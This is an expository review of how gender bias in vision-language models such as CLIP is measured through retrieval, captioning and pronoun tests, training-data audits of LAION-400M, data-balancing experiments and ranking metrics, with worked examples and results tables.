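# Measuring gender bias in vision-language models: retrieval, captioning and counterfactual tests and their limits

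## How vision-language models work and what counts as gender bias

A vision-language model processes images and text together. Some find pictures that match a search phrase, and others write captions or answer questions about a photograph. They learn from very large collections of images paired with text, mostly from the web, where men and women appear in different roles and are described in different words. Researchers who study gender bias examine how far the models' output repeats or strengthens these differences where gender should not matter.

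### Contrastive encoders and generative models

A contrastive encoder consists of two networks. One turns an image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the other does the same for a text. Both lists have the same length, so the model can compare a picture with a sentence directly. The usual measure is cosine similarity. For an image embedding v and a text embedding c it is

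S(v, c) = (v · c) / (‖v‖ ‖c‖),

which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles.

The best-known contrastive encoder is OpenAI's CLIP. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each training step, the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, which gives N × N scores. Training raises the N scores of the true pairs and lowers the rest. The loss function measures the model's error in matching each image to its text among the N texts in the batch, does the same for matching each text to its image, and averages the two errors. CLIP's batches held 32,768 pairs, so the model compared each image with its own text and 32,767 others.

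The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) points out that matching images with their text is the only supervision. Nobody tells the model what a doctor is. Anything that regularly accompanies the word "doctor" in the training pairs can help the model find the right match, including the gender of the people in the photographs.

A toy example shows how a search works. Suppose that embeddings had only two numbers each (CLIP's have about 500), that all had length 1, and that the query "a photo of a doctor" had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Three images are available:

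| Image | Embedding | Similarity to the query | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man in a white coat | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 1 |
| A woman in a white coat | (1.0, 0.0) | 0.80 | 2 |
| A bus | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.00 | 3 |

The model correctly ranks the bus last. Both people fit the query equally well, but a search page with room for one picture would show the man. A developer can also use the same scores to classify an image, by writing a list of candidate labels and taking the one with the highest score.

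A generative model writes text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Given an image and the text so far, it computes a probability for every possible next token, adds one to the text and repeats the step. *VISOGENDER* (Hall, Abrantes and colleagues, 2023) used these probabilities to test captioning models for bias. It gave the models a picture of a doctor with the opening "An image of a doctor and", then compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word. Models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL also answer questions about images one token at a time.

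This difference determines which tests are possible. An encoder returns a ranking, so researchers can count the men and women near the top. A generative model returns words, so researchers read its captions or tally its answers. Most published results come from open models of modest size. For example, the generative models in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2025) have 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Larger or closed models may behave differently.

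### Three things called bias

Studies use the word "bias" for at least three separate findings.

Unequal representation means that one gender appears less often than another. In *Are Gender-Neutral Queries Really Gender-Neutral?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2021) used CLIP to search a set of Flickr photographs for "a person is cooking". Only two of the top ten pictures showed women.

A model has unequal accuracy when it misdescribes one gender more often than the other. In *FACET*, Gustafson, Rolland and colleagues (2023) used a version of CLIP to sort photographs of people into 52 classes, mostly occupations and pastimes, and measured recall, the share of each class that the model identified correctly. Recall for gardeners was 16.4 percentage points higher when the person looked male. For nurses and dancers it was higher when the person looked female, by 12.9 and 21.7 points respectively. Some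 of these gaps follow familiar stereotypes, but others, such as an 8.3-point advantage for waiters who looked male, are harder to explain that way. In captioning, a model with unequal accuracy uses the wrong words for one gender more often than for the other.

Stereotyped association concerns which traits, jobs or objects a model connects with each gender. Radford and colleagues gave CLIP photographs of members of the US Congress and a list of labels that commercial image-recognition services had produced for the same pictures. CLIP attached "executive" and "doctor" disproportionately to men, and words for hair colour to women. Only four occupations went more often to women: newscaster, television presenter, newsreader and judge. The pattern depended on the minimum probability for counting a label. When the researchers lowered it from 4% to 0.5%, CLIP applied "executive" to both genders,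 and the labels typical of men became "suit" and "tie". CLIP produced these skewed labels even though it identified gender in the same photographs without error.

Hall and colleagues provide the clearest case of a model with one bias and not another. Their VisoGender dataset has 690 photographs covering 23 occupations, with equal numbers of masculine-looking and feminine-looking professionals. In the 460 pictures that show two people, such as a doctor and a patient, an encoder chooses between "the doctor and his patient" and "the doctor and her patient". In a separate test, the encoder searches the pictures of one occupation using the neutral text "the doctor and their patient".

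| Model | Accuracy on masculine-looking minus feminine-looking professionals | Surplus of men in the top ten results |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | −0.27 | +0.16 |
| SLIP | +0.14 | 0.00 |

CLIP chose the right pronoun far more often for women but favoured men in the search, so accuracy alone would suggest the opposite bias. Its surplus of 0.16 means an average of 5.8 men and 4.2 women among the first ten pictures. SLIP, a related encoder trained on a much smaller collection, returned equal numbers of men and women on average but was more accurate on men. Its mean surplus of zero covers 23 occupations with a standard deviation of 0.24, so individual occupations leaned towards men or women and cancelled out. An accuracy gap can also arise because a model favours one of the two pronouns. If it leans towards "her", it will be right about more women and wrong about more men.

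### What counts as unbiased

Every bias score compares a model with how an unbiased model is expected to behave. Search tests commonly expect equal shares of men and women. Wang and colleagues, for example, expect a fair model to return roughly as many men as women for a gender-neutral query, meaning one that names no gender. This standard assumes that the query carries no information about gender, and when the query names a job, it ignores how many men and women actually do that job.

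Expecting equal shares of men and women in search results also assumes that the pool of images is balanced. The images that Hirota and colleagues selected from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday scenes, show 3,156 men and 1,568 women. A program that picked from them at random would return men about two-thirds of the time and would look biased, even though gender played no part in its choices. Hirota and colleagues therefore drew equal numbers of men and women before they tested any search model.

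Another reference point is the real share of women in an occupation, which studies in English usually take from US labour statistics. Hall and colleagues compared the accuracy gap between men and women in their pronoun test with this share. For BLIP-2, a captioning model, the gap varied with the share of women, and the model did relatively better on men in occupations with few women, such as engineering. CLIP's gap showed no such pattern.

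The real share is a suitable benchmark for testing whether a model exaggerates existing gender differences, but it does not settle whether a search page should reproduce them. Wang and colleagues argue, citing earlier work on image search, that skewed results themselves reinforce stereotypes. Using US figures also assumes that one country's workforce is the right standard for a model with users everywhere. For many queries, such as those for "unkind" people, there are no official figures on the share of women. Even when the share in the results is correct, women may still be ranked lower. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) cites a Pew Research Center study which found that, for many occupations, Google Image Search ranked pictures of women lower than pictures of men.

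Neither kind of share is much help for captions, because each picture shows a particular person. A common standard is that a caption should mention gender only where the image makes it visible. Human writers often break this rule. *Exposing and Correcting the Gender Bias in Image Captioning Datasets and Models* (2019) documents COCO captions in which people wrote "man" or "woman" when the photograph did not show the person's gender, apparently guessing from the surroundings. A model trained on such captions learns to make the same guesses.

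The visibility standard assumes that viewers agree on when gender is visible and that appearance justifies a gendered word. It also departs from the idea that fairness means identical treatment in every context. *BioPro* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) calls that approach "difference-unaware" and criticises it. If a photograph plainly shows a woman, a caption that says "woman" is accurate, and replacing every such word with "person" would lose information.

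Tests of unequal accuracy have the least disputed target, a gap of zero between men and women. But a small gap is a good result only if the model is also accurate. On VisoGender's pictures of a single person, the encoder FILIP had a gap of only 0.06, yet it chose the right pronoun 41% of the time, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing.

### Perceived gender and the main image sets

All these comparisons require labels for which pictures show men and which show women. The people in the photographs are almost never available to ask, so the labels record perceived gender, which an annotator or a classifier infers from appearance. This may differ from the person's gender identity.

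Annotators mostly agree on the gender of people in images. Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023), in *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, had three crowd workers label each person and found that all three chose the same gender in 92.5% of cases. They had cropped the pictures first so that a setting such as a kitchen or a football pitch could not influence the answer. Even high agreement cannot show that the gender viewers perceive matches how the person identifies. When Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, had people in COCO labelled, annotators gave contradictory answers most often for children, people with hidden faces and people whose looks ran against gender stereotypes, such as women with short hair.

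Some studies infer gender from captions instead of asking annotators to label it. Wang and colleagues count an image as male if at least one of its captions contains a masculine word and none contains a feminine word. They define gender as biological sex, but their rule is based on the words caption writers used.

Most label schemes offer two genders and an "unsure" or "unknown" option. *A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) left out a non-binary category because nobody can read gender identity from a picture and only the person concerned can report it. Its annotators instead judged whether a person looked "predominantly feminine" or "predominantly masculine". Gustafson and colleagues did let annotators mark attributes outside the gender binary, but the label applied to only 95 of about 50,000 people, too few for most statistical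 comparisons. Later studies inherit the two-gender scheme. Hirota and colleagues, for example, cover only men and women because most existing benchmarks do. The published scores therefore provide almost no information about how these models treat non-binary people.

Six image sets recur in this research. Kärkkäinen and Joo (2019) built one of them, FairFace, to correct the excess of white faces in earlier collections.

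| Image set | Contents | Size | Who assigned the gender labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO with gender labels | Everyday scenes, five captions per image | 28,315 people in 15,762 images | Three crowd workers per person (Zhao and colleagues): male, female or unsure |
| Flickr30K | Flickr photographs with captions | 31,000 images | No annotators; Wang and colleagues derive labels from caption words |
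| FairFace | Single faces, mostly from Flickr, balanced across seven racial groups | 108,501 images | Three crowd workers per face, then a manual recheck where a trained model disagreed: male or female |
| FACET | People in 52 occupations, sports and pastimes | About 50,000 people in 32,000 images | Trained annotators in six countries: more stereotypically male, more stereotypically female, outside the binary, or unknown |
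| MIAP | Varied photographs from Google's Open Images | 454,331 people in 100,000 images | Human annotators: predominantly masculine, predominantly feminine or unknown |
| PHASE | Web images with the text that accompanied them online | 35,347 people in 18,889 images | Three crowd workers per person (Garcia and colleagues): man, woman or unsure |

Tests often use only some of the images in these datasets. Many studies exclude pictures of several people because a photograph of a couple has no single gender label. Under that rule, Hirota and colleagues kept 5,960 of MIAP's 100,000 images, including 1,459 of women, and 4,724 of COCO's 15,762. Even before such filtering, FairFace's public release contains 97,698 images, about 11,000 fewer than its creators reported, according to *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022).

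## Audits of training data: how much of the bias is inherited

Training pairs are an obvious possible source of a contrastive encoder's bias, but they are difficult to audit. OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so most audits study LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million image-text pairs from the web, and OpenCLIP, a family of open models that follow CLIP's design. Public web collections also lack labels for the people in them. *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examined gender and occupations in part of LAION-400M as a possible explanation for OpenCLIP's bias, but it inferred gender from pronouns in the captions, which many web captions lack.

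### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) labelled the people in the images in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*. LAION distributes links instead of image files, and some links no longer worked, so they used the 375.7 million image-text pairs they could still download in September 2022, about 91% of the original.

An object detector first drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million in all. The researchers chose a low confidence threshold to avoid missing people. One annotator checked 200 images and judged 82.5% of them correct. Another 10% had a box around something that was not a person, and 7.5% lacked a box for someone. The researchers then dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images.

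Three generative models (InternVL3-2B, Phi-3.5-Vision and LLaVA-1.6-7B) each labelled a sample of 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" (containing people of different genders) or "unclear". The researchers selected 100,000 of these boxes, 25,000 per category. All three models agreed on the label for each selected box, except for about a quarter of the "mixed" boxes, where the researchers accepted agreement between two models because the category was rare. They trained a classifier built on SigLIP, an encoder similar to CLIP, on 80% of this set and ran it on every box in the collection.

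The classifier was right on 97.2% of the test boxes, but this overstates its accuracy because those boxes also came from cases on which the labelling models agreed. Against human labels, it scored 95% on PHASE and 90% on FACET, where the researchers suspect errors in the labels. Two people also labelled 648 LAION images by hand. On these images, the classifier never confused men with women, but it sometimes assigned a gender where the annotators chose "unclear" or "mixed". In some of these cases, the person was mostly hidden and the classifier relied on clothing. Such guesses could slightly inflate the links between gender and context that the audit measures.

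About 42% of the boxes show men, 35% show women, and the rest are mixed or unclear. Only 17% of the images show both men and women, so a model has many chances to associate a caption with one gender.

The captions also differ by gender. Girrbach and colleagues searched them for 63 crime-related words. Among the matching images that showed only men or only women, the share of men was 1.57 times that in the collection as a whole. Among captions that an automatic sentiment score rated positive or negative, 33% of those for images of men were negative, compared with 21% of those for images of women.

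### From caption counts to CLIP's associations

The same labels can be used to test whether these patterns reappear in models. Girrbach and colleagues took words for social roles, occupations and traits from two lists, keeping those that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. One list, mostly roles and occupations such as "sailor" and "homeowner", supplied 2,261 words. The other, from *Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models*, supplied 356.

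Each word's score is the share of images showing women, out of all images that have the word in their caption and show only women or only men. If 150 of 1,000 such images for "sailor" showed women, the word would score 0.15.

They then measured how strongly an OpenCLIP model trained on LAION-400M links the same word with each gender. Given a set F of images of women and a set M of images of men, the score is

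d(c) = [mean similarity of c to F − mean similarity of c to M] / standard deviation of the similarity of c to all images in F and M.

If the average similarity is 0.24 for women and 0.26 for men, with a standard deviation of 0.02, then d(c) is −1, so the word is one standard deviation closer to men than to women. Dividing by the standard deviation puts all words on a common scale.

The last step is a straight line that predicts d(c) from the share of women. Its quality is

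R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared deviations of d(c) from its mean).

An R² of 1 means that every word lies on the line, and 0 means that the line predicts no better than the average. For the list of roles and occupations, R² was 0.57 when the images in F and M came from the face dataset CausalFace, 0.64 with images from PHASE and 0.71 with images from LAION-400M itself. The pattern held across 12 CLIP models. The fit was weaker for the other list, probably because it contains many adjectives that also describe things other than people.

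Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results as 60 to 70% of gender bias being predictable from the data. This percentage is the share of the variation in CLIP's gender bias across words that can be predicted from how often each word accompanies women. It does not mean that 60 to 70% of biased outputs come from the training data, or that balancing the data would remove that much bias. R² also cannot reveal bias amplification, in which a model links gender to other content more strongly than its data does, because doubling every d(c) would leave R² unchanged.

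Labelling errors and indirect links weaken the fit, so the unexplained 30 to 40% does not necessarily come from the model either. A word that rarely appears with people can still pick up a gender association from words that often appear beside it. Using a curve instead of a straight line raised R² by only one to three percentage points.

A more serious limit is that nobody trained the same kind of model on altered data to see whether its bias changed. Without that test, even counts that predict a model's bias well cannot identify one dataset as the cause. Words such as "ballerina" probably appear with images of women in most web collections, so counts from LAION-400M might predict the bias of a model that was not trained on it. The results for Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, suggest this. Its developers trained it on parts of the larger LAION-5B, which the researchers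 had expected to be similar to LAION-400M. The LAION-400M counts still predicted the share of women in its pictures with an R² of 0.64 for one version and 0.63 for another.

### Retraining on balanced data

In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of balancing training data, using more than 150 CLIP models. The data were English-language image-text pairs from WebLI, Google's web collection. Each model in the main experiments was trained on 1 billion pairs, using the original data, a balanced version, or one followed by the other.

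The experiments separate two problems. Representation bias is a preference for one gender when the image gives no reason for it. Association bias is stereotyped association, here between gender and occupation. To reduce both, the researchers labelled gender and occupation with an image classifier and with keyword matching in the captions. An algorithm then gave each pair a weight q between 0 and 1, the probability of keeping it. Let s be 1 if a pair shows a woman and 0 otherwise, let π be the target share of such pairs, and let y be 1 if the pair concerns a given occupation. The weights should bring two averages close to zero:

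E[q(s − π)] ≈ 0 and E[q(s − π)y] ≈ 0.

The first condition brings the share of women to its target, and the second removes the correlation between women and the occupation. The same conditions apply to men and to every other occupation on the list. The algorithm could meet all of them while keeping 90% of the data.

Balancing gender within occupations may not remove the bias. Even if half the pilots in the data were women, a model could still associate cockpits with men, because machinery may appear more often with men in other images. The researchers therefore made a second balanced version of the data that also broke the link between gender and 42 objects and settings suggested by a language model, such as briefcases, tools and computers.

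The test for representation bias compared the probabilities of "man" and "woman" on 8,000 images from ImageNet, which mostly shows things other than people. Models trained on the original data favoured "man", and more training data did not help. Both balanced versions of the data reduced this preference, and adding the 42 proxies helped most in models with long embeddings and a lot of training data. Balancing also reduced association bias, the link between gender and occupation, but less with the proxies than without them, probably because the algorithm could not satisfy all the extra conditions at once.

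A model's preference for "man" depended mainly on the data it was trained on last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its associations between gender and occupation changed gradually with the total time spent on balanced data, whether that came first or last. A short round of further training on balanced images can therefore correct the preference for "man" but leave most of the stereotypes about jobs in place.

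The clearest figures come from a larger run, in which Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained SigLIP models on 10 billion examples from a filtered, higher-quality part of WebLI. They showed each model a random photograph of a man and one of a woman and had it choose which person held a given job. The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between how often each model chose the man and how often it chose the woman, for the occupation where that difference was largest.

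| Test images | Original data | Balanced data | Reduction in the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 | 23% |
| UTKFace (single faces) | 38.2 | 33.7 | 12% |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 | 28% |

On FairFace, the model trained on the original data chose one gender about 69% of the time for the worst occupation, and balancing the data reduced this to 65%. The drop is direct evidence that the training data cause part of the bias, which correlations in LAION cannot show. Most of the worst gap remained, but it could still come from the data, through mislabelled images or proxies that nobody listed. The researchers point out that balancing an incomplete set of proxies can even strengthen a model's dependence on gender.

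After balancing, the models recognised men and women about as well as before. In the smaller models, balancing improved image classification but made retrieval worse. The cause was a loss of pictures of people, since the balanced data contained about 25% fewer objects labelled "adult". Few ImageNet pictures show people, but about 40% of COCO images have captions that mention them. Deleting pictures of people at random produced the same gains and losses. In the SigLIP run, retrieval improved slightly, with the share of COCO images with a correct caption among the top five results rising from 86.0% to 87.1%. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues recommend using balanced data from the start of training, combined with methods that act during or after it.

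### Training on generated images

Web collections now also contain AI-generated images. Image generators have gender biases, so each new generation of models trained on their output might be more biased than the last. Chen, Hirota and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* by replacing real images with ones that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from the same captions. They replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the images in two collections, then trained OpenCLIP on one (2.8 million web images from CC3M) and two captioning models on the other (COCO).

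OpenCLIP's results depended on the test. When the model searched CC3M for the image that matched a caption, the difference in success between images of men and of women shrank as generated images replaced real ones. There was no clear trend in the same search on COCO, or in a test of whether images of men or of women lie closer to the phrase "a photo of a person" than to a phrase that names the gender.

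The captioning models did not become steadily more biased either. The table shows two measures. Excess leakage is how much better a classifier guesses a person's gender from the model's captions than from human ones, after the researchers mask the gendered words. The error rate is the percentage of captions that use words for the wrong gender.

| Generated images | ClipCap: excess leakage | ClipCap: wrong gender (%) | Transformer: excess leakage | Transformer: wrong gender (%) |
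|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.6 | 5.0 | 3.6 | 11.0 |
| 20% | 3.8 | 4.7 | 7.6 | 12.1 |
| 40% | 5.1 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 14.6 |
| 60% | 3.9 | 4.5 | 5.3 | 10.7 |
| 80% | 4.1 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 11.1 |
| 100% | 3.5 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 13.2 |

For the Transformer model, excess leakage doubled when 20% of the images were generated, then fell below its starting level as that share increased. Testing only the 20% mixture would therefore have shown a strong increase in bias. Caption quality changed little up to 80% and then dropped sharply.

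Chen and colleagues offer two explanations. The original collections were already skewed (COCO, for example, towards men), so biased replacements may have changed little. Stable Diffusion 1.5 also tends to blur faces when it draws several people, which hides their gender and gives a model less to learn from. If the second explanation is right, the finding may not hold for newer generators, which may draw clear faces. Each replacement can change the sharpness of faces, the match between image and caption, and the mix of genders at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one matters. It also used less than 1% as many image-caption pairs as the original CLIP.

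### Does a larger dataset help?

In the WebLI experiments, more training did not weaken the preference for "man", and on unbalanced data it strengthened the link between gender and occupation. These results give little support to the common hope that more data will dilute stereotypes.

The effect of dataset size can also be tested with OpenCLIP, which includes models of identical design trained on 400 million and on 2 billion image-text pairs from LAION. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) found more hateful content in the captions of the larger collection. According to Girrbach and colleagues, a 2024 study by Birhane and colleagues showed that training on the larger collection can strengthen harmful stereotypes in models, such as labelling Black and Latino men as criminals. That result concerns race and gender together.

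In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) looked at gender separately. They had OpenCLIP choose the best-fitting label for each person from lists that included crime words, or adjectives for communion (warmth towards others) and agency (assertiveness and competence). Their score is the relative gap between men and women in how often the model applies a negative label. If it labels 12% of one gender and 8% of the other as criminal, the score is (12 − 8)/8 = 0.5, whichever gender has the higher rate.

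| Test images and encoder | Crime: 400 million pairs | Crime: 2 billion | Communion: 400 million | Communion: 2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace, smaller encoder | 0.45 | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| FairFace, larger encoder | 2.18 | 2.65 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| PATA (people in scenes), smaller encoder | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| PATA, larger encoder | 3.10 | 1.24 | 0.05 | 0.36 |

In the figures reported by Al Sahili and colleagues, seven of the twelve gender gaps for crime words, communion and agency grew with the larger collection, and five shrank. The gap for crime words grew in three of four comparisons, but the gap for communion shrank in three of four. These figures do not support their claim that every measure of bias got worse.

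The paper's abstract and results section also contradict each other on whether LAION data or OpenAI's data produces more gender bias. The abstract describes the LAION models as fairer on gender, while the results section describes them as more biased. At 400 million pairs, the LAION models had the larger gender gap in eight of twelve comparisons, which fits the results section better. The two models in each comparison differ only in their data source, so the source appears to matter, although its effect is uneven.

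A wider comparison, *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025), supports that reading. It tested 131 CLIP models trained on 26 datasets. For each model, it used a standardised difference much like d(c) to measure how closely the model associates different groups with pleasant and unpleasant words or images. The choice of dataset predicted the strength of these associations, but the numbers of training pairs and parameters had no significant effect. The analysis pools gender with race, age and flowers versus insects, so its evidence about gender is weaker than one would expect from 131 models.

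In *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested how accurately 194 models classified hair colour in celebrity photographs as blond or not. They split the photographs into four groups by hair colour and gender, and recorded each model's accuracy on its worst group, typically blond men. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Larger models were not reliably better. When models differed only in encoder size, the larger one had lower worst-group accuracy in 16 of 26 comparisons.

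Part of the benefit of more data may reflect better models, since worst-group accuracy also rose with ImageNet accuracy (a correlation of 0.68). Within LAION, models trained on the larger dataset did no better, averaging 76.0% on the worst group with 2 billion pairs against 79.0% with 400 million, although the two averages cover different mixes of model designs.

Filtering for quality has also had mixed results. DFN is a family of datasets built by using a neural network to select images and texts that match well. Sarridis and colleagues found that models trained on its 5-billion-pair version averaged 86.2% accuracy on the worst group, the best of the datasets they compared, while those trained on the 2-billion-pair version averaged 73.3%. In the analysis by Ghate and colleagues, models trained on DFN had the strongest social associations of any dataset family. A better match between text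 and image can help a model recognise a blond man's hair colour without weakening the stereotypes in the text. A developer who picks training data by worst-group accuracy could therefore end up with a model that makes fewer mistakes about men and women but has stronger social associations.

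## Retrieval tests: who appears when the search names no gender

A retrieval test gives a contrastive encoder a gender-neutral query, such as "a photo of a doctor", and counts the men and women among the images it ranks highest. These images are close to what a user of an image search engine sees. The result depends on the metric used to score the ranking and on how uneven the gender split would be in a random ranking.

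### Four scores for one ranking

Wang and colleagues introduced Bias@K, where K is the number of top results counted. For one query it is

Bias@K = (men − women) / (men + women).

The count excludes images without a single clear gender, and a query that returns no gendered images scores 0. The published figure is the average over all queries. Positive values mean more men than women.

The other three scores come from recruitment. Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, developed measures for lists of job candidates on LinkedIn. According to Girrbach and colleagues, Berg and colleagues proposed using them for CLIP in 2022. For a gender g,

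Skew@K(g) = ln(share of g in the top K / target share of g),

and MaxSkew@K is the larger of the values for men and women. NDKL, or normalised discounted cumulative KL-divergence, covers the whole ranking. At each rank i it compares the gender mix of the first i results with the target:

KL(i) = Σ over genders of s(i) · ln(s(i) / t),

where s(i) is a gender's share of the first i results and t is its target share. NDKL is the weighted average of these values, with weight 1 / log₂(i + 1) at rank i, so early ranks count more.

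Suppose a search returns seven men and three women in the order below, and the target is an equal split.

| Rank | Person shown | Men so far | KL(i) | Weight | KL(i) × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | 1 of 1 | 0.693 | 1.000 | 0.693 |
| 2 | Man | 2 of 2 | 0.693 | 0.631 | 0.437 |
| 3 | Man | 3 of 3 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.347 |
| 4 | Woman | 3 of 4 | 0.131 | 0.431 | 0.056 |
| 5 | Man | 4 of 5 | 0.193 | 0.387 | 0.075 |
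| 6 | Man | 5 of 6 | 0.243 | 0.356 | 0.086 |
| 7 | Woman | 5 of 7 | 0.095 | 0.333 | 0.032 |
| 8 | Man | 6 of 8 | 0.131 | 0.315 | 0.041 |
| 9 | Woman | 6 of 9 | 0.057 | 0.301 | 0.017 |
| 10 | Man | 7 of 10 | 0.082 | 0.289 | 0.024 |
| Total | | | | 4.544 | 1.808 |

The four scores are:

- Bias@10 = (7 − 3) / 10 = 0.40
- Skew@10 = ln(0.7 / 0.5) = 0.34 for men and ln(0.3 / 0.5) = −0.51 for women
- MaxSkew@10 = 0.34
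- NDKL = 1.808 / 4.544 = 0.40

Reversing the order of the ten pictures leaves Bias@10 and MaxSkew@10 unchanged, because both ignore rank within the top K. NDKL falls to 0.18, since women now appear at ranks 2 and 4. Replacing every man with a woman and vice versa changes Bias@10 to −0.40 but does not affect MaxSkew@10 or NDKL, because they measure the size of an imbalance and not its direction.

None of the scores measures relevance. A model that returned five random men and five random women for every "doctor" search would have a perfect Bias@10. Researchers therefore usually report search accuracy as well. *From Global to Local* (2025) pairs MaxSkew with a measure of whether the model finds the correct caption equally often for images of each group.

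With two genders and equal targets, MaxSkew@K for a single query equals ln(1 + |Bias@K|). This relation can fail once researchers average the scores over queries. If one search returns seven men and three women and another returns the reverse, the average Bias@10 is 0 and the average MaxSkew@10 is 0.34. Opposite stereotypes, such as those about engineers and nurses, can therefore cancel out in the average Bias@K. They still raise the average MaxSkew@K because it can never be negative, but so does every accidental imbalance.

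NDKL has a similar problem. Geyik and colleagues give 0 as the ideal value, but no list can reach it when the target is equal numbers of men and women, because the first result always shows one gender or the other. Even a list of ten results that alternates between men and women scores 0.16.

Scores from different papers are often not comparable. Geyik and colleagues derived their targets from the pool of qualified candidates, which was 40% male in their example, while most tests of vision-language models use an equal split. Their formula uses the natural logarithm, which is −0.69 for 0.5, but their worked example gives −0.3, the base-10 value. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) drops the minus signs before taking the maximum. On the invented ranking above, its version would give 0.51 instead of 0.34.

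MaxSkew and NDKL remain in use. *Selective Test-Time Debiasing for CLIP via Reward Gating* (2026) reports both for neutral queries and combines MaxSkew with accuracy into a single score for comparing mitigation methods.

### Neutral captions on COCO and Flickr30K

Wang and colleagues set up the first of these tests in 2021, partly to evaluate two mitigation methods. For queries, they used human-written captions of COCO and Flickr30K photographs, with every gendered word replaced or deleted. "A little girl" became "a little child", and "a female surfboarder" became "a surfboarder". They searched with CLIP and with SCAN, an older model that they trained separately on each image set.

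| Images searched | Model | Bias@1 | Bias@5 | Bias@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | SCAN | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| COCO, 1,000 at a time | CLIP | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| COCO, 5,000 | SCAN | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| COCO, 5,000 | CLIP | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | SCAN | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.40 |
| Flickr30K, 1,000 | CLIP | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.36 |

Both models returned more men than women in every test. A Bias@10 of 0.26 corresponds to about 63 men for every 37 women among the gendered images. This ratio leaves out pictures of landscapes, mixed groups and people described without gendered words in the captions, so it does not give the share of men in all results. The scores at K = 1 are lower partly because any query whose top image has no clear gender counts as 0. Wang and colleagues found that the scores levelled off from about K = 5 and recommended Bias@10 as the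 more stable measure.

These figures reflect what a user of such a collection would see, but they do not isolate the model's contribution, because the images were not balanced by gender. The two-to-one ratio of men to women in the COCO pictures that Hirota and colleagues later selected would alone produce a Bias@K of about 0.34, more than CLIP's 0.26. The two studies chose and labelled their images differently, so 0.34 is not the exact chance level for the 2021 test, but a positive score on COCO is still weak evidence of a biased model.

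The queries create a second difficulty. Each one describes a particular photograph, which the model should rank first. A search engine that always did this would have a Bias@1 equal to the surplus of men in the collection, so it could score 0 only if the collection were balanced.

Wang and colleagues also ran a test that used gender labels from crowd workers rather than captions. The images were the top 100 Google Image results for each of 100 occupations. For each occupation, they compared CLIP's average similarity between the job title and pictures of men with its average for pictures of women. The two averages differed by 0.011 on average, with large gaps for telemarketers, chemists and housekeepers. Because this method compares averages, it does not depend on how many men and women are in the collection.

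### VisoGender: one dataset, two tasks

VisoGender is balanced by gender, unlike COCO and Flickr30K. Hall and colleagues collected its 690 photographs by hand from Google Image Search, Pexels and similar sources between March and May 2023, and labelled perceived gender themselves. Each of the 23 occupations has 10 pictures of a professional alone with an object, such as a doctor with a stethoscope, and 20 of a professional with another person, such as a patient. Those 20 are divided equally among the four possible combinations of gender.

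The dataset includes only occupations with enough pictures in every category. It leaves out plumbers because its creators could not find five suitable photographs of a female plumber with a male client. This rule therefore excludes some of the most gender-segregated jobs, where stereotypes may be strongest.

In the pronoun task, the model chooses "his" or "her" for the professional in a picture. The table gives the average accuracy for men and women, with accuracy on men minus accuracy on women in brackets, in percentage points. BLIP-2 and GIT are captioning models and the rest are encoders.

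| Model | One person | Two people of the same gender | Two people of different genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 92% (−14) | 79% (−18) | 36% (−35) |
| OpenCLIP, 2 billion pairs | 96% (−7) | 77% (−42) | 44% (−32) |
| OpenCLIP, 400 million pairs | 84% (−27) | 80% (−26) | 46% (−33) |
| SLIP | 77% (+14) | 51% (+12) | 34% (+17) |
| DeCLIP | 87% (+6) | 74% (−14) | 29% (−19) |
| FILIP | 41% (+6) | 49% (+36) | 50% (+37) |
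| BLIP-2 | 92% (−9) | 93% (+6) | 60% (+9) |
| GIT | 96% (−7) | 97% (−7) | 48% (−47) |

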